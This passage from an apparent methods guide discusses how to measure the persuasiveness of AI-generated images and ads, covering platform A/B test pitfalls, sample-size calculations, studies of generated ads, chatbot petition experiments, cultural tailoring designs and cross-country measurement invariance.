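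Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, compared audiences on 86 traits, including 72 numbers that Meta's model uses to represent a person when choosing ads. Across 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 0.2 standard deviations. That figure overstates the problem for a researcher who changes only the picture, because many advertisers deliberately give the two versions different audiences or budgets. Among tests with the same audience, budget and bids, the figure was 14.4% when the objective was a purchase or similar action and 5.1% when it was awareness.

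An advertiser may not mind divergent delivery. If Facebook will also choose the audience in the real campaign, the advertiser needs to know the combined effect of picture and algorithm. But divergent delivery is a problem for anyone who wants to know how persuasive a generator's pictures are, because a good or bad result could be due to the algorithm's choice of audience rather than the pictures.

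### Holdouts, stricter settings and regions

One remedy is a holdout group of people who could have seen the ad but didn't. In Meta's lift tests, the control group goes through the same auctions as everyone else, but when the campaign's ad wins, Meta removes it and shows the next-best ad. The algorithm therefore treats both groups alike. In 3,204 lift tests, Burtch and colleagues found gaps between the groups of more than 0.2 standard deviations in only 0.16% of comparisons, about what chance would produce.

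A lift test gives a sound estimate of one picture's effect on the people the algorithm chose for it. But Braun and Schwartz point out that the results for two pictures aren't comparable, because the algorithm may choose different people for each. If the street picture raises support by 3 points among mostly riverside viewers, and the nursery picture raises it by 2 points among mostly hillside viewers, both estimates can be correct even if the street picture isn't more persuasive.

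Showing the control group a placebo works well in a survey but can fail on a platform, because the algorithm targets the placebo like any other ad. In the Detroit test, women made up 57.0% of the audience for one public service announcement, about school attendance, and 50.8% for the other, about a police sports charity.

Researchers comparing two pictures can leave fewer decisions to the algorithm. Burtch and colleagues recommend asking it to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking clicks, and keeping the audience, budget, bids, schedule and placement identical. They also limit how often each person sees the ad. They found no sign of imbalance in three past tests with nearly all of these features, or in a new test of five pictures shown 1.8 million times in total. In 17 older tests that met the same criteria, about 3% of the gaps on the 72 numbers exceeded 0.2 standard deviations,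 though the tests as a whole looked balanced.

Braun and Schwartz doubt that an experimenter can ever turn off divergent delivery. Burtch and colleagues disagree with them less than it seems, since they also say that these settings can't guarantee balanced audiences. Outsiders can at least check whether the audiences differ in age or gender. If the t-statistic for either difference is above 1.5, the audiences probably also differ in ways the platform doesn't report.

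An experiment can also randomise regions, for instance by running the campaign in some districts and not in others. This works well for measuring votes, because officials publish results by district, and it captures any effect on people who hear about a picture from a neighbour. But people in the same district resemble one another, so the experiment needs a larger sample. With m people in each district and a share r of the variation in turnout lying between districts, it needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that randomises individuals, or 11 times as many for districts of 1,000 voters and an r of 0.01. Adjusting for turnout at the last election would reduce the number considerably. If the street picture ran in some districts and the nursery picture in others, the algorithm could still pick different kinds of people for each.

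The cleanest solution is to avoid the algorithm. A campaign can email each person on its mailing list a randomly chosen picture, or have its own website show each visitor one of two pictures at random. Everyone assigned to a picture then has the same chance of seeing it.

### How many people a field experiment needs

Clicks are rare, so even a large relative difference takes many impressions to detect. The formula used earlier for survey experiments also works for click rates, with p(1 − p) as the variance, where p is the click rate. To have an 80% chance of telling a click rate of 0.65% from one of 0.76%, an experiment needs about 91,000 independent impressions per group. Repeated impressions to the same person are not independent, so in practice it needs more. The result would apply only to the two pictures compared, not to the generators that made them.

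Effects on purchases are much harder to measure. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median 95% confidence interval on the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of 25% might therefore have lost 25% or earned 75%.

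*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, a 2013 draft, works through a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Half of any extra sales is profit, so sales must rise by 35 cents per person for a return of 25%. Average sales are $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Needed per group |
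|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.65% to 0.76% | 91,000 impressions |
| Turnout | 50% to 50.4% | 245,000 people |
| Sales per person | $7.00 to $7.35 | 720,000 people |

*For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive.*

The last two rows assume that everyone in the treatment group sees the ad. Meta's lift tests compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they saw the ad. If only a tenth of the treatment group sees it, a 2-point effect on those people becomes 0.2 points for the whole group, and the experiment needs 100 times as many people. Recording which people in the control group would have seen the ad avoids most of this dilution.

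Skipping randomisation would be worse. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades 1 viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people the platform chose to show it to were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than others, simply comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't would exaggerate its effect about 600 times.

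The turnout figure comes from one of the largest experiments on political advertising, *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023). During the 2020 US presidential election, an organisation spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The experiment covered 2 million voters in five closely contested states. The ads did not change turnout on average. They raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people predicted to lean towards Biden (standard error 0.2) and lowered it by 0.3 points among those predicted to lean towards Trump (standard error 0.3).

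If eight months of professional advertising moved turnout by less than half a point, a report that one generated picture moved it by five should make us look for a mistake. A local levy might leave more room for persuasion than a presidential race, but a small town has too few voters to test this. With 30,000 voters split evenly between treatment and control groups, an experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 1.6 points or more, even if everyone in the treatment group saw the picture. It would also miss changes in how people vote, because American public records show only whether someone voted.

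### Generated and human-made ads from the same campaign

The largest study of generated ads, *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), uses records from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. In July 2023, Taboola gave its advertisers a free image generator based on Stable Diffusion 2, a model from 2022. The researchers looked for "sibling ads", which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, some with generated images and some with human-made ones.

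In the raw figures for these ads, people clicked on 0.76% of impressions with generated images and 0.65% of those with human-made images, a relative advantage of about 17%. This advantage disappeared when Exner and colleagues compared siblings only with each other. The odds of a click were then about 7% lower for generated images, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% lower to 6% higher. The raw advantage must therefore have come mainly from differences between the sets of siblings. For example, generated images may have made up more of the impressions in campaigns that attracted more clicks anyway.

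The study's reported size seems to vary between versions. The full dataset has 16.4 billion impressions of 305,121 ads, but the comparison of siblings uses 4,633 ads with about 370 million impressions. News reports in January 2026, such as The Hans India's *Harvard-backed study of 500 million ad impressions*, gave a total of more than 500 million, which may reflect a different way of choosing the ads. But the click rates were again 0.76% and 0.65%, and a February 2026 summary, Netzer's *AI in Disguise*, again gave 16 billion impressions and 4,633 siblings. It is better to treat all of these as one study than as several studies that replicate a finding.

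The versions also differ in emphasis. Some headlines say that generated ads match human-made ones, while others say that generated ads outperform them if they don't look AI-made. Both claims come from the same analysis. Exner and colleagues had five people rate each image on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated".

| | Doesn't look AI-made | Looks AI-made |
|---|---|---|
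| Generated image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

*Raw click rates. Images rated "not sure" count as not looking AI-made in the first row.*

In the full statistical model, a generated image rated definitely human-made had 33% higher odds of a click than a human-made image with the same rating. A generated image rated definitely AI-made had 21% lower odds than a human-made image with that rating. There was almost no difference in the middle of the scale. The 33% increase applies to a small minority of the generator's output, since only about 6% of generated images were rated definitely human-made.

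Nobody randomised how artificial the images looked, so an image that looks AI-made may also have garbled lettering or an ugly composition, and people may avoid it for that reason without thinking about AI. Exner and colleagues adjusted for 18 visual features, which helps but can't cover every such difference. Their findings on what makes an image look AI-made also changed. The 2025 draft says that people saw the more attractive images as human-made, whereas the 2026 summary says that attractiveness tends to signal AI. In both versions, strong colours look artificial and large faces look human.

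Comparing sibling ads is not a randomised experiment either, because Taboola's algorithm chose who saw each one. Exner and colleagues estimate that the generated images got about 27% fewer impressions per day. This difference only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), though they report it as no difference. A large bias is less likely because they got similar results from the first few days of each campaign, when the algorithm knew little about the ads.

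These results come from the generator Taboola offered in 2023, which is now outdated. When Exner and colleagues remade 48 of the ads with Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, people rated the new images as less artificial. If looking artificial does put people off, current generators should do better than Taboola's did.

### Tests on Google, Instagram and banner ads

Three smaller studies found that generated images got more clicks. In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) used human-made marketing images to write prompts for seven generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, and had people rate the results. TUM School of Management's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024) reports that the generated images consistently scored higher on quality and realism. In a field test, one generated banner ad had a 50% higher click rate than a professional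 stock photo.

The ratings cover far more images than the field test, so they are better evidence about the generators, but only about how good the images look. The 50% figure comes from comparing one banner with one photo. Stock photos are also a modest standard, since photographers take them for general use rather than for a particular ad.

Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested ads for beauty products on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps. They compared ads made by human experts, the same ads edited by AI, and ads generated entirely by AI. The fully generated ads got up to 19% more clicks, while the edited ones did no better than the originals. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by a company that sells AI advertising tools, reports that the click rate in this test rose from 3.73% to 4.44%, with 105,999 impressions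 and ten versions.

If each version received an equal share of the impressions, about 10,600, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between two versions would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, a relative advantage of 5% to 33%. In some versions, AI had also redesigned the product's packaging, which raised clicks further. That may be useful to a cosmetics company, but viewers of those versions were not choosing whether to click on the same product.

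The study also found that disclosing AI use cut the click-through rate by 31.5%, from 3.73% to 2.56%. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, this compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled human-made ones, so it mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the image. If unlabelled generated ads win more clicks than human-made ones, the label alone may reduce clicks by more than 31.5%. This drop is much larger than the effect in the experiments on labelled text, where support for a policy hardly changed. An AI label may make people less curious about an ad without weakening an argument they have already read.

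Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, tested images for an outdoor activities company on Instagram. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports average click rates of 0.98% for Daviet and Nishimura's system, 0.78% for another AI system designed only to make beautiful images, and 0.65% for a professional designer. Click rates also varied less for images from Daviet and Nishimura's system.

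Besides an image generator, their system includes a model that predicts which images will get clicks and another that predicts which will suit the brand, and it learns from tests as it goes. The designer had no such help, so part of the system's advantage probably comes from better selection, as when a campaign makes many videos and keeps the best. The other AI system's 0.78% may better reflect what image generation adds by itself.

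Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system's images had a click rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's newer human-made campaign. The system's advantage had shrunk from 51% to 4%, and detecting a difference that small would take about 256,000 impressions per group. The company's designers may have improved, or the system may have become less effective because it was trained on old tests. Both sets of images had far higher click rates than before, perhaps because people were booking holidays.

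None of the published summaries of these three studies mentions random assignment of viewers to ads in the field. On Google and Instagram, at least, divergent delivery could explain some of the differences. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers for describing such tests inaccurately. Together with the sibling ads, the studies make it fairly clear that generated images can compete with human-made ones for clicks, but they don't support a general estimate of how much better generated images perform.

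### What a click measures

Ipsos found that human-made ads did better than generated ones on a score that includes changes in people's choice of brand, while the studies of clicks found generated images equal or ahead. The studies may disagree because they used different generators and ads, or because they measured different outcomes. A click mostly shows that someone was curious. In a talk on the Taboola study, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues showed some of the sibling ads, including one with the headline "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" Someone who clicks on that may want to buy a gazebo or may only be curious about why they are so cheap.

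People who oppose the levy might click on the picture of the flooded street to leave an angry comment, while others might see it, decide to vote for the levy and scroll on. At a click rate of 1%, most of any persuasion probably happens in the 99% of impressions that don't lead to a click. If picture A has a click rate of 1% and changes nobody's mind, while picture B has a click rate of 0.5% and raises support by 2 points, a platform test would choose A.

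Counting what people do after clicking is better, as long as researchers divide by impressions rather than clicks. Suppose pictures A and B each get 100,000 impressions. A brings 1,000 people to the campaign's website, of whom 50 sign up to help, while B brings 600, of whom 42 sign up. B looks better per click (7% against 5%), but A led to more sign-ups from the same number of impressions. Dividing by clicks sorts people by something the pictures affected, which is the mistake described in the previous section. Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in purchases per click between generated and human-made images. Their comparison has the same weakness, and their estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 5% lower odds to 46% higher.

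Platforms can also survey people who did and did not see an ad, which Meta calls a brand lift test. This is probably the most useful tool they offer for studying persuasion, because it combines a proper control group with a question about attitudes. The ad could still bias the results if it affects who answers the survey.

### Petitions and donations

Experiments on political action that Hackenburg and colleagues published in April 2026, using text chatbots, suggest that measuring attitudes may not be enough either. UK adults spent about seven minutes talking to an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

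In the first experiment (N = 8,000), the conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the group behind it by 8 pence. In the second (N = 9,950), it raised the share who signed by 19.7 points and the share who chose to give money to that group instead of another by 6.1 points. Support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, or about 4 points on the levy scale.

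The lack of correlation noted earlier between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour rests on few data points. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second (about −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate correlation is still possible.

A direct comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures (16.2 points). A strategy that combined all the others was the most effective (23.7 points). Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, so a survey of attitudes would show little effect from a message that gets supporters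 to act.

This could matter even more for pictures. A picture of a flooded street contains little information, so it may have little effect on survey answers about the levy, but it might still prompt residents who already favour the levy to sign a petition or vote. This is a guess that needs testing with pictures, because a seven-minute conversation can include repeated requests for a signature and a picture can't.

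The levy campaign could run such a test on its own website by showing each visitor the generated street, a real photograph or no picture above a petition. If 10% of visitors sign without a picture and 12% sign with one, the experiment needs about 3,800 visitors per group to detect the difference reliably. People interested enough to visit the site are mostly supporters, so the experiment would be a reasonable test of whether the picture gets supporters to act, but a poor test of whether it wins over opponents.

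A safety evaluator can't test deceptive content in field experiments. If a false video of the council stealing flood money appears in real news feeds, researchers can't find everyone who saw it or a copy of it and tell them the truth. These tests therefore have to use surveys and mock feeds, where participants have consented and researchers can tell them afterwards what was false. A mock feed can still end with a real decision, such as whether to give part of a bonus to a flood charity.

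## Testing content tailored to a culture or a person

So far, the campaign has made each picture for the whole town, but a generator could also make a different one for every neighbourhood, language group or resident. Changing a message to suit a particular person, group or culture is called tailoring. It used to take a new photo shoot for each audience and may now take only a new prompt. The effect of tailoring is easy to overestimate, because a picture made for one audience may simply be a better picture that would be more persuasive to any audience.

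### Surface and deep changes

Health researchers have long tailored leaflets, videos and courses to ethnic minorities. Many use the public health researcher Ken Resnicow's distinction between surface and deep changes. *Case of Paradoxical Cultural Sensitivity* lists surface changes as the use of people, places, language, music, food and clothing familiar to the audience. Deep changes draw on the audience's values, norms, religion or family life.

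Suppose many residents moved to the town from another country. A surface version of the flooded street would include people who look like them and shop signs in their language. A deep version might show a family carrying a grandmother to safety, if the campaign has learned that duty to older relatives matters more to this audience than house prices. The surface version needs only a few extra words in the prompt, while the deep version requires knowledge of the audience and makes a different argument for the levy.

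Resnicow credits surface changes with making a message acceptable and deep changes with making it effective. Even experienced teams find deep changes hard. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* describes adapting health videos for new countries by changing the food, climate and communities they showed. Ideally, the team would also have adapted the videos to local family structures, gender roles and economic conditions.

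The evidence for that account is mixed. *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication*, a meta-analysis of 58 comparisons with 30,006 people, found an average correlation of 0.12 between tailoring and persuasion, equivalent to an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. Deep tailoring had a significantly stronger effect than surface tailoring. But *Effectiveness of Cultural Adaptations of Interventions Aimed at Smoking Cessation* found no sign that the depth of the changes mattered. In *Promising Directions*, a review of cancer care, adding deep changes to surface ones improved only quality of life. These two reviews cover whole programmes, including counselling, so the first meta-analysis, which covers messages, is probably the better guide to pictures.

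The studies may also mean different things by "deep". *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* reviewed the available guidance and found no method for deciding which changes count as deep. A researcher testing tailored pictures should therefore publish a list of everything that differs between the versions. To separate the effects of deep changes from those of other changes, the researcher could make four versions of the street: one with neither kind of change, two with one kind each, and one with both.

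Some deep cultural differences may affect how well a picture persuades. *The influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes* combined 133 samples from 22 countries. Emotional appeals persuaded people more than reasoned ones in collectivistic societies, which put more weight on the group than the individual. In individualistic societies, the two worked about equally well. So a frightening picture might have a larger advantage over a list of facts in some countries than in others, even if the faces and street signs in it stay the same.

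### The matched and mismatched design

Suppose the campaign makes one video for long-standing residents (audience A) and another for people who recently arrived from abroad (audience B). Researchers randomly assign the members of each audience to watch the version made for them, the version made for the other audience or a placebo. Support for the levy rises by these amounts compared with the placebo:

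| | Version for A | Version for B |
|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 5 points | 3 points |
| Audience B | 4 points | 4 points |

Audience A gains 2 points from seeing its own version instead of the other one, and audience B gains nothing. The tailoring effect is the average of the two:

[(5 − 3) + (4 − 4)]/2 = 1 point.

A researcher who tested only audience A would have reported a 2-point advantage from tailoring, but half of that comes from version A being the better video overall. Averaged over both audiences, version A raises support by 4.5 points and version B by 3.5. Testing both audiences cancels this difference, because version A's higher quality raises the measured effect of tailoring in audience A and lowers it by the same amount in audience B.

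A positive tailoring effect does not necessarily help the campaign. Showing each audience its own version raises support by 5 points in audience A and 4 in audience B, but showing everyone version A has the same effect, so the campaign did not need the second video. If version B had raised support by 6 points in audience B, tailoring would have beaten version A by 2 points there. Researchers should therefore measure the gain from tailoring by comparing the tailored versions with the best single version.

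A general version is also a useful comparison, because the version made for the other audience may put people off. If audience A moves 5 points for its own version, 4 for a general one and 3 for the other audience's, half of the 2-point gain of its own version over the other audience's comes from avoiding a bad match. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs or values. They found larger effects when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives.

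These tests need large samples. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average gain of 1 point takes about 4,900 people for each combination of audience and version, or 19,600 in all, not counting the placebo groups. Measuring attitudes beforehand could reduce the total to about 7,100. Dividing a sample by country makes small differences harder to detect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment on AI systems' manner, included 2,400 people in six countries. It could reliably detect differences of 0.16 standard deviations (4 points on the levy scale) overall, but only 0.40 (10 points) within one country. Tests of tailored content also need several pairs of videos.

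People in the same demographic group can differ in how closely they follow its culture. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services* describes a culturally adapted video that worked better for women who had adopted less of the surrounding society's culture. If the levy researchers put everyone born abroad in audience B, people who have lived in the town for thirty years will dilute any effect. It would be better to measure, before anyone sees a video, how strongly each person identifies with the culture.

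### Tailored content against no message

In the table, the two tailored versions raise support by an average of 4.5 points compared with the placebo. Less than a quarter of that increase comes from tailoring, and the rest comes from showing people a message about the levy at all.

Health studies show that the measured benefit of tailoring can depend heavily on what the tailored message is compared with. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* includes 12 tests of tailored messages about exercise. The tailored message did significantly better in all six tests that compared it with no message or an unrelated one, but in only one of the six that compared it with a general message about exercise. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, a meta-analysis, reports that tailored messages had an advantage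 of 0.29 standard deviations over no message and 0.16 over general messages.

The gap between the meta-analysis's two averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averages come mostly from different trials and their confidence intervals overlap. In the one trial included in both, tailored messages had an advantage of 0.34 over no message and 0.40 over general messages. The general messages may have been useless, or the difference may be due to chance.

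Tailored messages are usually only slightly more persuasive on average than other messages. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.20 between matching a message to people's motives and persuasion, and correlations below 0.10 for most other kinds of tailoring. Those correspond to about 0.41 and 0.20 standard deviations. An effect of 0.41 is larger than the entire effect of the political advertisements that Wittenberg and colleagues tested, so a real campaign probably should not expect it. The largest effects came from experiments that created a motive in the participants, which a campaign can rarely do, instead of measuring one they already had.

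### Why scores from two countries may not match

Suppose a developer tests the flood pictures in two countries, and support rises by 5 points in the first and 3 in the second. The pictures may have been less persuasive in the second country, or people there may have interpreted the question differently or used the scale differently.

Translation is the first thing to check. One translator can put the questions into the second language and another can translate them back, so researchers can compare the result with the original. This catches outright mistakes but can miss a bad choice of words. If the first translator renders "levy" with a word that normally means a fine, the second may still translate it back as "levy". Researchers should also ask a few local people to explain each question in their own words. Captions and voice-overs need the same checks.

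Even with a perfect translation, some people readily choose 0 or 100 while others stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement they read. Mixing statements for and against the levy reduces the effect of the tendency to agree, but does not correct for reluctance to use the ends of the scale.

Statisticians ask whether a set of questions has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. For each question, they model a person's answer as

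answer = a + b × attitude + error,

where *a* is the answer someone with an attitude of zero would give on average, and *b* is how far the answer moves when the attitude moves by one point. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What is the same in both countries | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the attitude | No scores yet |
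| Metric | Also *b* for each question | The effect of a picture |
| Scalar | Also *a* for each question | Average attitudes |

Suppose three questions measure support for the levy, and the word for "fine" lowers answers to one of them by 15 points in the second country. Two people with the same attitude, one from each country, will then differ by 5 points on the average of the three questions. Scalar invariance fails, and the developer would wrongly conclude that people in the second country like the levy less. The picture's effect is still comparable across countries, because the wording lowers the scores of the people who saw the picture and the control group equally.

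A difference in *b* is a more serious problem. If people in the second country avoid the ends of the scale, so that their answers move only 0.6 points for each point of attitude, a true effect of 5 points will appear as 3. That would fully explain the developer's result. It would also shrink one audience's measured gain in a matched and mismatched test, but would not turn a gain into a loss.

To test for invariance, researchers fit the model with *a* and *b* free to differ between countries, then force *b* to be equal, then *a* as well. If the model fits the data clearly worse after one of these steps, that level of invariance fails. The test requires several questions about each attitude, so it doesn't work for a single 0–100 rating. Researchers who have only one question can give everybody the same short description of a fictional resident and ask how strongly that resident supports the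 levy. If respondents in the two countries rate the resident differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

Measuring behaviour avoids rating scales, but other differences can still affect the results, such as how willing people are in general to sign or donate. This willingness complicates Google DeepMind's results from India.

### Local raters

A picture tailored to another country can fail to persuade people there because the generator depicted the country inaccurately. It may put the wrong script on a shop sign or dress everyone in festival clothes on an ordinary weekday. The test would then show only that this version was bad, not that tailoring is ineffective, so people from the culture need to check the pictures before the experiment starts.

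In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They judged the resulting images individually, then discussed them in a workshop. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked 34 people, most of them experts, to propose criteria for cultural sensitivity, using images for a history book and a fantasy novel as examples. An inaccurate costume matters more in the history book, so raters need to know how an image will be used. For the levy, they should know that residents will see the picture in a political campaign.

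Raters from the same country may disagree, and *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) reports their agreement separately for each country. It uses Fleiss' kappa, a score that is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Low agreement about stereotypes may reflect vague instructions or a real dispute within the community. Averaging the ratings would hide the disagreement, so researchers should also ask raters for their reasons.

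It makes sense to check a video's script as well as the finished video, because a script is much easier to correct. In *Evaluating the Use of Generative AI Videos for Health Self-Management*, a study from Macao, community workers reviewed AI-generated health videos once after the script and plot were ready and again after the final rendering.

The untailored pictures should go through as many rounds of checking as the tailored ones. A safety evaluator might also test unchecked pictures, since a foreign propagandist may not have local raters to check them.

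### Generated ads for particular countries

In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) tried to make an image generator better at tailoring ads to a country. Their system, CulGen, adds cultural symbols from existing ads to images from Stable Diffusion 3. They tested it with 100 advertising messages, such as a claim that a beer is as light as a feather, each aimed at China, France, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico. Software scored how well each image matched the country and the message on a scale from 0 to 1.

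| | Match with country | Match with message |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| CulGen | 0.81 | 0.69 |

CulGen made the country in an ad easier to recognise but the message harder to identify. A light beer ad has not clearly improved if it is now obviously French but no longer about light beer. Four people from China, India and the Middle East also compared images for France, China, the Emirates and India. They generally preferred CulGen's, though nobody from France judged the French ads.

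Most of the changes were superficial. The French ads gained an Eiffel Tower and the Chinese ones gained dragons, which may strike people who live there as tourist clichés. Aghazadeh and Kovashka warn against exaggerated symbols and stereotypes. The 13,172 ads they drew symbols from were also lopsided, since a model classified 78% of them as aimed at the US, the UK, Canada or Australia.

The study did measure persuasiveness, but in a separate experiment with AI models as judges. The models chose between ads that were identical except for the race or gender of the person shown. When GPT-4o judged the images, white people accounted for 27% of the winners, compared with the roughly 17% expected for each of the six groups if race made no difference. This result shows a bias in the model, but it is weak evidence of which ad would persuade an audience in Mexico or China.

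In *GeoReward*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used records from Alibaba, their employer, of how often shoppers in ten countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, clicked on different images of the same product. Their best model correctly predicted which of two images had the higher click rate 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard fine-tuned model tended to give the same answer whichever country was specified.

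Some of the remaining errors may come from the data. Liu and colleagues counted one image as preferred if its click rate was at least 10% higher than the other's. At a click rate of about 1%, reliably detecting a gap that small takes roughly 155,000 impressions per image, so some of the recorded preferences may be due to chance. The platform may also have shown the two images to different kinds of shoppers.

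The model also needs a lot of local data. When Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the training data for Chile, accuracy there fell from 61% to 53%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, though they describe the result as keeping over 85% of the accuracy.

They then trained a system to design product backgrounds for each country. In about 60% of comparisons, their own prediction model rated the system's images above the ones shoppers had preferred. Since they had trained the system to score highly on that same model, the result does not show that shoppers would click more.

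### Tailored videos for Somali American teenagers

In *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026) tested generated content on its intended audience. They used ChatGPT and the video editor CapCut to make four one-minute ads for an online programme about food advertising. They randomly assigned 230 Somali Americans aged 11 to 19 to watch either an ad tailored to their culture or one like the health ads they usually see. Each kind had one version for younger teenagers and one for older teenagers.

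| Outcome | Advantage of cultural tailoring | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance (1–5) | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Liking (1–9) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Intention to use the programme (1–7) | 0.38 | 0.26 |

*Assuming that the published coefficients are in scale points, as their size suggests.*

The result for intention only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the researchers did not check who later signed up. Cultural tailoring did not increase the number of thoughts that viewers wrote down about the ad, which counts against the theory that tailoring works by making people think harder. Tailoring to age had no significant effect on any measured outcome.

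The ads also differed in ways that have little to do with Somali culture. Simenec and colleagues told ChatGPT to use exaggerated language and testimonials in the typical ads, and evidence and motivating language in the tailored ones. Teenagers from any background might prefer ads with evidence and motivating language. Showing both kinds to teenagers who are not Somali American would have tested this. If they had preferred the tailored ads by the same margin, the advantage would come from the ads being better in general rather than from their cultural tailoring.

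Tailoring seemed to work best on the teenagers who identified most strongly as Somali. But the average identity score was 3.84 out of 4, so this finding must depend heavily on the few teenagers with lower scores, which weakens it as evidence that the cultural match mattered.

Studies outside the US and Europe have examined related questions. In *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context*, Hussain, Schmälzle and colleagues (2025) had 186 people in the United Arab Emirates rate road safety messages by GPT-4 and by human experts, but the messages were text. In *AI-Driven Health Messaging and Epistemic Justice in the Global South*, Addie and McNealy analysed 120 health messages from Nigeria and Kenya, 40 of them by AI, but did not test them on an audience. In a summary on EMPHNET's *Vaccines and motherhood*, they describe the AI messages as more creative but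 more prone to errors.

### Tailoring to one viewer

A campaign could also tailor a picture to someone's personality or values. *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for this purpose, with 28,454 images that encourage 596 kinds of behaviour, such as not smoking. About half of the images came from OpenAI's DALL·E and half from Google Image Search. The 2,521 raters, all Korean, scored from 0 to 10 how strongly each image motivated them, then answered questionnaires about their personality, values and moral views.

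Kim and colleagues trained models to predict each person's ratings. Without any information about the viewer's psychology, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the real ratings. Adding the viewer's values raised this to 0.25, but adding their personality did not raise it. Adding values also reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 3.78 to 3.40 points. That is still large, since guessing 5 every time would give an error of about 3.2 if all eleven possible ratings were equally common.

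Even this small improvement may not be useful to a campaign. Suppose people who value tradition rate every picture 2 points higher than others do. Knowing their values would improve the predictions, but the same picture would still be best for everyone. Tailoring helps only if different people prefer different pictures. The message seems to matter much more, as average ratings ranged from 1.70 for "Do squats" to 8.19 for slowing down near pedestrians.

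The ratings measure perceived persuasiveness. People who already did what the image encouraged gave higher ratings (5.0 against 4.3). Older people also gave higher ratings, but they may have found the images more motivating or used the scale more generously. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Kim and colleagues also had models write descriptions of images for particular viewers, but another model scored the results.

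*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020) tested a fake video aimed at a particular group. In October 2019, 278 Dutch people watched either a real clip of a leading Christian Democrat or a deepfake in which the politician jokes about the crucifixion. The researchers expected the joke to offend Christians the most.

| | Real clip | Deepfake |
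|---|---|---|
| Christians | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-religious people | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Very religious people who had voted for the party | 5.4 | 4.7 |

*Average opinion of the politician, from 1 to 7.*

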